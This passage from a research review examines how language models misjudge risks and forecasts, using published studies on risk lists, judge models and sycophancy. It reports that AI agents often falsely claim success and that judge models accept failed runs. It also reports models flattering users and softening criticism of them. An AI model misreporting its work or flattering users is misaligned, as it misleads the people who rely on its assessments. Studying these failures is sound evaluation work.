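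With a few solved examples in the prompt, the models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had placed in classes A to C. When the prompt also told them to reason step by step before answering, the share rose to 41.0%. For class C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of error. The step-by-step instruction raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 23.7% to 53.3%. But because QM is a common class in the data, a model can become more accurate by choosing it more often, even if it dismisses more of the dangerous cases.

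Some errors overstated the risk. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 meters ahead of a car that was already slowing down. A model assumed that the driver could hardly avoid a collision and chose class D, while the engineers chose B. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), expert panels simulated by models also rated one cyberattack scenario as more likely to succeed than human panels did, at 51–61% compared with 30–39%.

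Small errors can compound when an assessment multiplies several estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that models' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average, but warned that the total risk might still be too low. If a risk is the product of four factors and each is 6% too low, the result is 22% too low.

### Long lists that miss the main risk

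GPT-4's plan for the Helsinki health center beat every professional's average score. Reviewers praised how much it covered, though several called it generic. One complained that it listed general construction risks but omitted critical ones, such as whether people could still use the workspace. This was central to the project because part of the health center was to stay open during the renovation.

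Generic construction risks, such as late deliveries, bad weather and design changes, are easy to list because they depend only on the type of project. The most important risks often come from combining facts about one project. In *Intelligent Risk Identification in Construction Projects* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read a 606-page specification for a new court complex in Zagreb and listed the risks. In their summaries of the first phase, GPT-5 listed uncertain soil and groundwater conditions, while Gemini listed a large, deep garage whose design relied on only nine boreholes. Gemini also identified the need to keep the courts open while builders moved the two transformer stations that powered them.

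A manager can act on the more specific warnings. However, they do not show that Gemini found the most important risks, because the researchers had no project risk register to compare with its list.

A long list of risks shows what goes wrong in similar projects, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does, so the reader can't tell which risks matter. Readers can miss the main risk even when it is on the list. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five models listed the risks of using AI in a branch of lung medicine. All five mentioned that doctors might lose their skills, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey, 118 specialists had made it their top research priority.

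A longer list of problems can be more useful even if a smaller share of them are serious. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), security testers who could use a language model reported an average of 15.3 problems, compared with 5.6 for those who could not. High and critical problems made up a smaller share of the findings from testers with a model (61.4% compared with 73.2%), but those testers still reported more of them on average (9.4 compared with 4.1).

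Suppose a company plans to replace its payroll system, and experts identify ten risks. Nine are ordinary, each with a 10% chance of costing 200,000. The tenth is that the only contractor who understands the old system will leave before the company has moved its data. This risk has a 40% chance of costing 2 million. Two models review the plan.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 30 | 5 |
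| Experts' risks found | 9 | 3 |
| Contractor risk found | No | Yes |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| Share of expected loss found | 18% | 86% |

The last row weights each risk by its probability *p* times its cost *c*:

weighted recall = Σ (p × c) for the risks found / Σ (p × c) for all the risks

The ordinary risks have an expected loss of 20,000 each and the contractor risk 800,000, for a total of 980,000. The risks Model A found account for 180,000 of that total, and those Model B found account for 840,000. A's unweighted recall is three times B's, although only B found the contractor risk, which is by far the largest. Precision would not reveal this problem either, because a warning such as "suppliers may be late" can't be shown to be false.

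A fair test also needs a strict rule for what counts as a match. "Key staff may leave" should not earn full credit for the contractor risk, because it would apply to almost any company. To measure how generic a list is, evaluators can also score it against the experts' risks for an unrelated project. If A's list matches 90% of the risks for its own project and 80% of those for the unrelated one, the list depends little on the plan that A read.

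Testers should also limit the length of the lists or score only the first few entries, since a busy manager may read no further. They should record a severity of zero for any risk a model leaves out, because A's ratings could look perfect if testers compared only the risks that A found.

### Failed tasks accepted as successes

Reviewing finished work should be easier, because the result already exists. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of AI agents doing tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Human annotators had found that 43% of the runs succeeded. The models saw the last five screenshots of each run and the agent's own account of its reasoning and actions.

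The table shows six of the judges. The signed error is the share of runs that the judge accepted minus the share that succeeded, calculated from the published rates. The last column covers a subset of 284 difficult runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Signed error | Difficult failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
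| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | +2 points | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 20% | 3% | +10 points | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 13% | 19% | −1 point | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | −7 points | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 26% | 5% | +13 points | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 54% | 0.2% | +30 points | 99% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate but made opposite errors. A company that used Gemini to check its agents' work would overestimate how much was finished, while one that used GPT-5.2 would redo many tasks that were already complete. Haiku was also strict, but its two kinds of error nearly canceled out.

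Most judges leaned toward acceptance, with 23 of the 27 accepting failed runs at a higher rate than they rejected successful ones. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Failed runs outnumbered successful ones by only about 1.3 to one, which explains little of the imbalance. On the difficult runs, 17 judges accepted more than half of the failures.

Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' leniency to the agent's own account of what it did. Removing the text about its reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw affected 5–7%, about as many as asking the same judge again (6–9%). If judges rely mostly on the text, an agent that wrongly reports success, as many do, can mislead them.

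However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that final claim, because removing the text also removed the record of what the agent did, and the judges became less accurate without it. When Sun and colleagues removed only the reasoning and kept the actions, 11.6% of verdicts changed. A direct test would keep the actions and screenshots the same and vary only whether the agent ends by reporting success or admitting doubt.

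## The asker's stake and the effect of the advice

An agent's account of its own work can sway the model that judges that work. The person who asks for an assessment can also sway the model, and usually hopes for a good result. For example, a manager who has spent a year preparing for an audit is unlikely to write as neutrally as the researchers in the previous sections did.

### A message before the question

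Most tests of bias start a new conversation for every question. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested how an earlier user message affects a model's answers. They took scenarios for nine biases, including the planning fallacy, from Malberg and colleagues' survey. Eight models each answered every scenario with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that showed one of the nine biases.

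The neutral message is needed as a control to tell whether a model was reacting to the bias in a message or just to being in a conversation. A language model wrote the messages, and three models checked that each one sounded natural and clearly showed the intended bias. The set has 24,300 messages, 300 for every pairing of a bias in the scenario with a bias in the message.

The bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a decision, one worded neutrally and one worded to bring out the bias. The table shows the average size of the score across all nine biases, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

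| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Six models were more biased after a biased message than with no message. But a neutral message raised the bias score in seven models, and in six the score was higher after a neutral message than after a biased one. Most of the increase therefore came from having a conversation at all. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models resist the bias in a user's message when it is obvious.

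Only the planning fallacy rose above its no-message level in all eight models, whichever bias the message showed. Even a neutral message raised it by more than 0.08. Weerasekara and colleagues think models are more prone to it because a planner's optimism appears as a short timeline, which is less noticeable than an extreme claim.

It is less clear whether models pick up the user's own optimism. Across the nine biases, a message that showed a particular bias did not raise that bias in the models' answers more than other messages did. Only for the planning fallacy, in at least seven of the eight models, did the matching message raise the score more than would be expected from the other messages. Weerasekara and colleagues report very small p-values for this, but the test compares the matching message with only eight others, so it would rank highest by chance one time in nine. The models also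 all read the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent experiments would be.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. The main analysis ignores the sign of scores that can be negative, so a model that became too cautious could count as more biased. An appendix describes a different scale, from 0 to 1, on which a higher score would mean more optimistic choices. Neither version compares the answers with real outcomes.

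All eight models date from 2024, but the result is a reason for caution in how researchers test newer ones. The planning fallacy ranked low in Malberg and colleagues' survey, which used questions with no conversation before them. A manager who discusses a project with a model for half an hour and then asks for a completion date may get a more biased answer than that ranking suggests.

### The user's own work and other people's

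A more direct test of flattery keeps the text the same and changes only whether the user is presented as its author. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models commented on the actions of "the narrator," then received the same post as a message from the user. The table shows how often three of the models implied that the post's author had acted wrongly. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

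| Model | Someone else's post | The user's own post |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 43.5% |

Nearly all the changes favored the user. Claude withheld 27.7% of its criticisms when talking to the author, the lowest share of the seven models. Llama withheld the highest share, 46.3%. Claude never criticized a user whom it had cleared when the same person was presented as a stranger.

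The two prompts also differed in what they asked for. The prompt about the narrator asked for comments on the person's actions, while the user's message contained only the post, so models may have criticized users less partly because the request was vaguer. The experiment shows that models were more lenient toward users than toward strangers, but it does not show which judgment was fair, because these conflicts have no agreed verdict.

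Li, Menon and colleagues repeated the test with 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions. The models rarely went from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it, but they often softened their disagreement. When the user was the post's author, Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 13.2%. Such softening could mislead a manager even if the assessment listed every gap.

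Models withheld even more criticism when they had information about the user's mood. When the system prompt, which the user doesn't normally see, described the user as lonely, the share of criticisms withheld rose by 12.9 percentage points on average. Describing the user as distressed raised it by 10.3 points, and describing them as joyful raised it by 7.8. Some assistants store details about their users, so a manager who once mentioned a stressful month might get a milder review later.

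Other experiments found that models favor the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models were more sycophantic toward opinions stated in the first person than toward the same kind of opinion attributed to a third person, by an average of 13.6%. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) presented both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and switched which side was the user's. The switch moved GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 logits (log-odds units), enough to take a model from 99% support for one side to 99% support for the other.

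Flattery seems to be rarer when an answer can be checked. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that models validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. The Reddit figures, which come from personal disputes, therefore probably overstate the effect on a question such as whether a policy requires backups. They may be a better guide to questions that call for more judgment, such as whether a plan is sound.

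The problem can still occur with technical material. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) asked models to find signs of poor design in computer code. Adding a user's expectation to the prompt changed up to 72% of the verdicts on the same code.

No published experiment appears to report whether models rate the same business plan differently when it is the user's own rather than someone else's. The benchmark *Syco-bench* compares how models rate ideas attributed to the user and ideas attributed to another person. It includes three other tests of flattery and deference, and a model's scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model that does not side with the user in an argument may still overrate the user's ideas.

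*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) is the closest test on planning documents. It labeled identical research proposals as the judging model's own or as another's. The label changed the ratings, but the shift reversed for feasibility, so an overall score could hide two opposite biases. This doesn't show flattery, because the supposed author was the model rather than the user. The same design would test for flattery in assessments of a company's plan if the label named the user as the author.

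### Why a neutral prompt can miss the effect

A neutral test prompt gives the model nobody to please. Let *b* be a model's bias when the user seems neutral, and *s* the number of points by which it shifts toward the answer that a user hopes for. If a share *q* of users hope for a good result and the rest hope for a bad one, the average bias in real use is

b + q × s − (1 − q) × s = b + (2q − 1) × s

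Suppose a model has no bias with neutral users but shifts its assessments 15 points toward what other users hope to hear. If 90% of the people who request assessments want good news and the rest want bad news, its assessments will be 12 points too favorable on average. A test with neutral users would miss this bias, and so would a test that averaged over equal numbers of hopeful and doubtful users, because the two shifts would cancel out. Testers need to report the results for hopeful and doubtful users separately.

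The form of the request also matters. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that models give in to users more often when a disagreement is framed as conversational feedback than when it is framed as an evaluation task. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy changes substantially depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. A model may therefore give different assessments of the same files to a user who asks "Is the firm ready?" and one who says "I think we're ready."

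This could explain why the models' answers in OptimismBench changed little depending on whose plan they were assessing, since every version asked for the same probability and none revealed what the user hoped to hear. A small average change can also hide large shifts in opposite directions. GPT-4.1, for example, favored the user on average across the 60 disputes but turned against the user in some of them. The null result is encouraging for managers who ask for a probability without stating their own view, but it is weak evidence about those who ask for feedback on work they are proud of.

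### More accurate and even more confident

The damage from a misleading assessment depends on how much its reader believes it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how likely their answers were to be right. In the first experiment, without advice, people got 66% of the questions right and thought they had got 70% right. In the second, some participants saw a model's answer, others also saw its stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. All of them could then revise their answers.

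Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence even more. Their overconfidence, which began at about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not make people significantly more accurate. It was a poor guide because it exceeded the model's accuracy by much more than people's confidence exceeded their own.

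The advice mostly affected people who had been unsure and hardly changed those who were already confident. Among the unsure, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 11.9 when they also saw its confidence, but overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points, respectively. When a model's stated confidence was 80–90%, its answer made people more overconfident but no more accurate.

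More accurate judgments can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a manager will book an audit only if they are at least 75% sure that their assessment of the firm is right. Without advice, they are right 66% of the time and feel 70% sure, so they wait. With a language model's answer, they are right about 72% of the time but feel about 80% sure, so they book the audit even though their accuracy is still below 75%. In a mathematical model by Sun, Li and colleagues, overconfident people similarly invest too much and can lose more than they gain from being more accurate.

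Models can also make people overconfident without telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with help from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and everyone started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and said how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them another set between rounds.

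| How the chatbot chose or presented examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Instructions to praise and validate the participant | 11.8% |
| Sets that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

With no special instructions, the chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as it did when Batista and Griffiths told it to be sycophantic, and even fewer people found the rule. They attribute this to the evidence the chatbot gives rather than to praise. Suppose someone thinks "even numbers" and "even numbers that rise by two" are equally likely, and the chatbot gives 8-10-12 as an example. If that set is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, one example raises the person's belief in that rule from 50% to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%. This reasoning would be sound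 if the examples were random, but if the chatbot picked them to fit the person's guess, they are no evidence for it.

If a manager says the firm is ready and asks a model for supporting evidence, a long list of strengths will feel like confirmation. Every strength may be real, but the model might have found just as many for a firm that was about to fail.

People may fail to notice that advice is poor because they like it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in the journal *Science* that found participants preferred sycophantic models to blunter ones even when the advice was bad. The models' advice about relationships also made people more convinced that they were right. According to The Decoder, telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence on their judgments, and neither did a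 more neutral style. If business advice works the same way, a label saying "generated by AI" will do little to protect the reader of a flattering assessment.

### Executives and Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment on how advice changes business forecasts. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then asked ChatGPT about the stock, while the other half discussed it with their peers, and everyone made a new forecast.

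The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured people, while peers were usefully skeptical.

ChatGPT may also have expected the recent trend to continue. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models put too much weight on past trends when they forecast stock returns, even though the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who adopted such a forecast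 would become more optimistic and more overconfident, as the participants did.

The change in the executives' forecasts is better evidence than the loss of accuracy. They were all forecasting Nvidia's share price on the same date, so a single jump in the price could have made the optimistic forecasts the more accurate ones. Repeating the experiment with 50 companies, including some whose shares had been falling, would test accuracy more fairly. It would also show whether ChatGPT makes executives more optimistic in general or just more inclined to expect recent trends to continue.

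## Prompts and review procedures as corrections

An executive who suspects that ChatGPT's forecast for Nvidia is too optimistic can prompt it for a more skeptical one. The new forecast will probably be lower, but it will be more accurate only if the old one was too high.

Suppose a prompt lowers every forecast of success by *c*, and *m* is the average signed error before the change. The Brier score then changes by

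change = c² − 2cm

Subtracting the same amount from every forecast improves the Brier score only if the forecasts were too high on average and the cut is less than twice the average error. The best cut equals the average error and improves the score by the square of that error. Claude's forecasts for Fezzi's cancer trials were 9.6 percentage points too low on average, so subtracting 5 points from each would have worsened the Brier score from 0.101 to about 0.113.

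The formula also helps explain why a prompt works. If the score improves by about as much as the formula predicts, the prompt has only made the model's assessments more negative. A larger improvement suggests the model has become better at telling good cases from bad ones.

### Warnings and harsh instructions

Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. The model's Skew (how far its success and failure estimates, added together, depart from 100%) had averaged +10.0. With the warning, its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (both rounded). They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

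That comparison is unreliable because the paper does not specify which questions the mean covers. Across all 60 scenarios, GPT-5.4's estimates averaged 54.2 for success and 55.5 for failure, so 49.5 matches neither figure nor their average. If the mean covers only success questions and the failure estimates stayed the same, Skew fell by 3.6 points. If it covers both kinds equally, the total of the two answers fell by about 7 points, which would remove about 70% of the Skew.

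Neither reading shows that GPT-5.4 became less optimistic. If it had followed the warning and lowered its success estimates and raised its failure estimates by 5 points each, its Skew and overall mean would have stayed the same.

The effect of harsh instructions is clearer in the study by Marino and colleagues, which had experts' ratings for comparison. Their standard prompt asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair." For GPT-4o, they also tested one prompt without this instruction and another that asked instead for critical scores that were "harsh but fair." The last two columns, calculated from the published errors, show the total rating points by which GPT-4o was above or below the experts' median on the 120 excerpts.

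| Instruction | Signed difference | Absolute error | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Rank correlation | Points too lenient | Points too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous but fair | +0.458 | 0.558 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 61 | 6 |
| None | +0.492 | 0.575 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 64 | 5 |
| Harsh but fair | +0.125 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.791 | 46 | 31 |

The harsh prompt cut the average leniency by almost three-quarters but made the other three measures worse. It removed 15 points of leniency and added 25 points of strictness, so much of the apparent improvement came from new errors canceling old ones. The rank correlation also fell, which suggests that the prompt made the model harsher on some of the wrong excerpts. A company might still prefer the harsh prompt if a point of leniency does it more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a point of strictness, but it shouldn't expect a more accurate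 list of problems.

Giving a model a role can work better than giving it a warning on questions with a known right answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus classic questions from psychology experiments. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility made its answers more rational. Adding further information meant to reduce bias did not help. These were old models, and the textbook problems could be solved by applying the right rule, whereas there is no such rule for predicting whether a payroll project will finish in June.

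### Instructions to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues tested a more specific instruction on the software repairs described earlier. An ordinary reviewer estimated the chance that a finished repair was correct. A second reviewer, running on the same model, had to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. The table shows both reviewers' Brier scores and two comparison scores calculated from the published figures. The first comparison lowers the ordinary reviewer's estimates by the same average amount as the search did, and the second uses the model's true success rate as every estimate.

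| Model | Overestimate, ordinary | Overestimate, bug search | Brier, ordinary | Brier, bug search | Brier, uniform cut | Brier, true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 points | 26 points | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The bug search made all three models more accurate, but lowering every estimate by the same amount would have worked nearly as well. For GPT, the search lowered estimates by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 on successful ones, so it hardly helped separate the two. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Those differences suggest that the search found some real faults, though with 100 tasks they could be due to chance.

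The search sometimes found the actual fault. One failed repair was supposed to make a library website return an additional identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. A bug-hunting review cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

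These tasks suited a pessimistic prompt because most repairs failed. Opus 5 already tends to underrate its finished programs, so a prompt that lowered its scores by another 14 points would probably make them less accurate. The written list of faults may still be useful, since a person can check each one.

### Prompts written for forecasting

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of forecasting prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models from 2024 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added an instruction. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. The table shows how much some of the instructions changed the score in the main analysis, which adjusts for differences between questions and models.

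| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
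| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

The two best prompts, both about base rates, improved the score by 5% to 7%. But with 37 prompts to test, one or two useless ones would look effective by chance. After a correction for this, only the two worst prompts, which were harmful, differed clearly from the control. A simpler analysis that ignored the grouping of forecasts by question and model did find a reliable benefit from both base-rate prompts.

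Asking a model to act like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, had almost no effect. A longer prompt written by superforecasters made results worse. It told the model to state the odds of an event, think of two or three related statements, and revise the odds as if each were true. In a second study with six models, this prompt worsened the score by 0.023.

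Bayesian reasoning means updating a probability by how strongly each piece of evidence favors one outcome, which is sound in principle. Telling models to use it made their forecasts more extreme, with an average distance from 50% of 19.9 points, compared with 13.4 for the control. Extremeness can't be the whole explanation, because asking models to reason step by step also moved forecasts away from 50% but slightly improved their accuracy.

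The benefits of the better instructions were not additive. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning had no effect, and the best combination improved the score by 0.009, which could be chance.

Newer models don't seem to respond much better to corrective prompts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested two alternative prompts on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra. One asked the model to build a structured reference class from the relevant literature, and the other asked it to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither systematically improved accuracy.

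A larger gain in a different experiment came mostly from lowering the average forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read news articles and forecast 500 events, of which 15% happened. They then stressed base rates in the prompt, told the model to discount speculative coverage, and gave it fewer, more relevant articles. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, while its average forecast fell from 49% to 39%. Lowering every original forecast by 10 points would have brought the score to about 0.19. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, and the same model with the original prompt and no articles scored 0.159.

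### Reference class forecasting with a model

These prompts asked the model to supply a base rate from memory or from what it had read, rather than giving it one. Reference class forecasting depends on a record of past cases, which the prompts left out. A manager who wanted to use the method properly to estimate the chance that a firm will pass its first security audit would need a record of how similar firms did on theirs.

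1. **Choose the class.** Someone with no stake in the answer picks the comparison group before the model reads the firm's files, for example first audits of firms with 50 to 200 employees. A model that chooses after reading a persuasive application could settle on a flattering group, just as a manager could.
2. **Retrieve the rate.** The manager or a program counts the outcomes in actual records. Say that 20 of 50 such firms passed, which gives 40%. If the model looks up the cases itself, it should list them so that someone can check the count. A base rate that the model made up will look just as precise as a real one.
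3. **Adjust for the firm.** The model reads the files and says how far the firm's chance differs from 40%, and why.

The third step is where the inside view can return. A manager can check the adjustment by converting both probabilities to odds:

strength of evidence = [p / (1 − p)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here *b* is the base rate and *p* is the model's final answer. If the model moves from 40% to 85%, the result is 8.5, which means the firm's files would have to be 8.5 times as likely to look this good at a firm that passes as at one that fails. A clean trial audit last month might be that informative, but a written policy usually isn't. Evidence only 1.2 times as common among firms that pass as among firms that fail would move the estimate from 40% to 44%.

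Asking what evidence justifies a factor of 8.5 is a plausible but untested safeguard. Lu and Zhang give a reason to use it, at least for small models. Their forecaster was badly wrong when genuine news coverage pointed to the wrong outcome, and they suggest that it treated any relevant article as strong evidence.

Few experiments give the model a base rate. OptimismBench and the startup forecasting experiments did, but they did not also include a persuasive plan that could draw the model's estimate away from it. No published experiment appears to give a model the recorded overruns or audit results of similar organizations, let it adjust for the case at hand, and score the result.

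*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a related test, which compared forecasts that models made from the question alone with forecasts they made after seeing an outside probability. Seeing the probability improved their Brier score slightly, from 0.102 to 0.098, but it cut by 53% the benefit of combining the model's forecast with the outside one, presumably because the model had moved toward the number it saw. This suggests that a manager who plans to average a model's estimate with a base rate should ask for the estimate before revealing the base rate.

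A real base rate is also only a starting point. Applying the completion rate of older cancer trials to Fezzi's newer trials would have scored 0.193. Three of the four models did better, though perhaps partly because they had memorized some of the outcomes.

### Premortems and opposing cases

In a premortem, planners imagine that the project has already failed and explain what went wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a version of this as one of 37 instructions. It improved the Brier score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant, and combining it with another scenario exercise made the score 0.004 worse than the control. As worded in a combined prompt, their version has the model imagine both that the event has happened and that it has not. A manager's premortem covers only failure, so it might lower the forecast more.

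A premortem is mainly meant to find risks, which a Brier score doesn't measure. A fairer test would compare the risks a model lists with and without a premortem, scoring each list by the loss-weighted recall from the section on plan reviews.

One experiment suggests that models are poor at saying in advance what a forecast will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, define a crux as a question on which repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. They asked models to list the cruxes beforehand for 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, then compared several finished forecasts of each event to list the actual cruxes. The predicted and actual lists matched less often than if the same cruxes had been divided between them at random.

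For example, a model predicted that forecasts about a possible bankruptcy at Frontier Airlines would depend on whether the company kept enough cash. One question that actually divided the forecasts was what a standard bankruptcy-risk score indicated. The model may still have been right that cash mattered, because even a serious risk isn't a crux if every forecast treats it the same way. The models were also mostly small, and for events such as the bankruptcy they had to name the cruxes without the search results that the forecasters later saw.

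Reading several finished assessments worked better. For the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61% of the cruxes found in nine, and seven revealed 83%. A manager could request five assessments in separate conversations and look for the facts on which they differ, such as whether the backups count as tested. Reber and colleagues tested whether this method finds disagreements, but not whether it makes the final forecast more accurate.

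There is less evidence for arguing the opposite case than its popularity suggests. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, having a model simulate a debate improved Brier scores by only 0.003. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that in real debates between two models, the debaters put their own chance of winning at about 73% on average. If one side must win, the two chances should average 50%, so the debaters were about 23 points too confident. A manager can use the arguments from such a debate but should ignore the debaters' probabilities.

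A model's response to the opposing case may depend on whether it can see its own first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models advice that contradicted their initial choice and compared their confidence with that of an ideal reasoner. When the first answer was hidden, the models lost far too much confidence in it (−0.30, where 0 is ideal). When it was visible, they remained slightly too confident (+0.09). Criticism might therefore make an assessment too gloomy in a new conversation but change it too little in the original one. Nobody has shown that either arrangement produces an accurate assessment of a company.

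### Repeated runs and several models

Asking the same model again mostly shows whether its answer is stable. In Fezzi's study, a typical forecast moved by only about 2 percentage points between runs, so averaging several runs could not have removed a bias of 4 to 10 points. DeepSeek was an exception, with 21% of its forecasts jumping between 0 and 100 across six runs. In those cases, a single answer from such a model is close to random, and a second run is an easy way to check for this.

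Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that they are right. Kaddour and colleagues found that, before software repairs began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models reviewed finished repairs and were told to search for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and their shared judgments were right more often, but still only 38% of the time.

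Another common precaution is to take the lower of two estimates, one made before the work and one after. Compared with using the later estimate alone, this reduced the average overestimate from 39 to 29 points for GPT and from 34 to 26 for Claude, but only from 55 to 54 for Gemini. Taking the higher estimate increased the overestimate, but for GPT and Claude it was the most reliable of the methods tested at ranking successful repairs above failed ones.

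Having a model reconcile several answers is better supported. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) had GPT-5.1 revise forecasts alongside related questions. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.143, and the inconsistency between answers to a question and its opposite fell by 22%. A model trained for the task lowered the score to 0.138 with just ten separate forecasts of the same question. A manager could ask in separate conversations whether the firm will pass, whether it will fail and whether the auditor will find a major gap, then have a model revise the answers together. The answers would be more consistent, but they could all still be too favorable.

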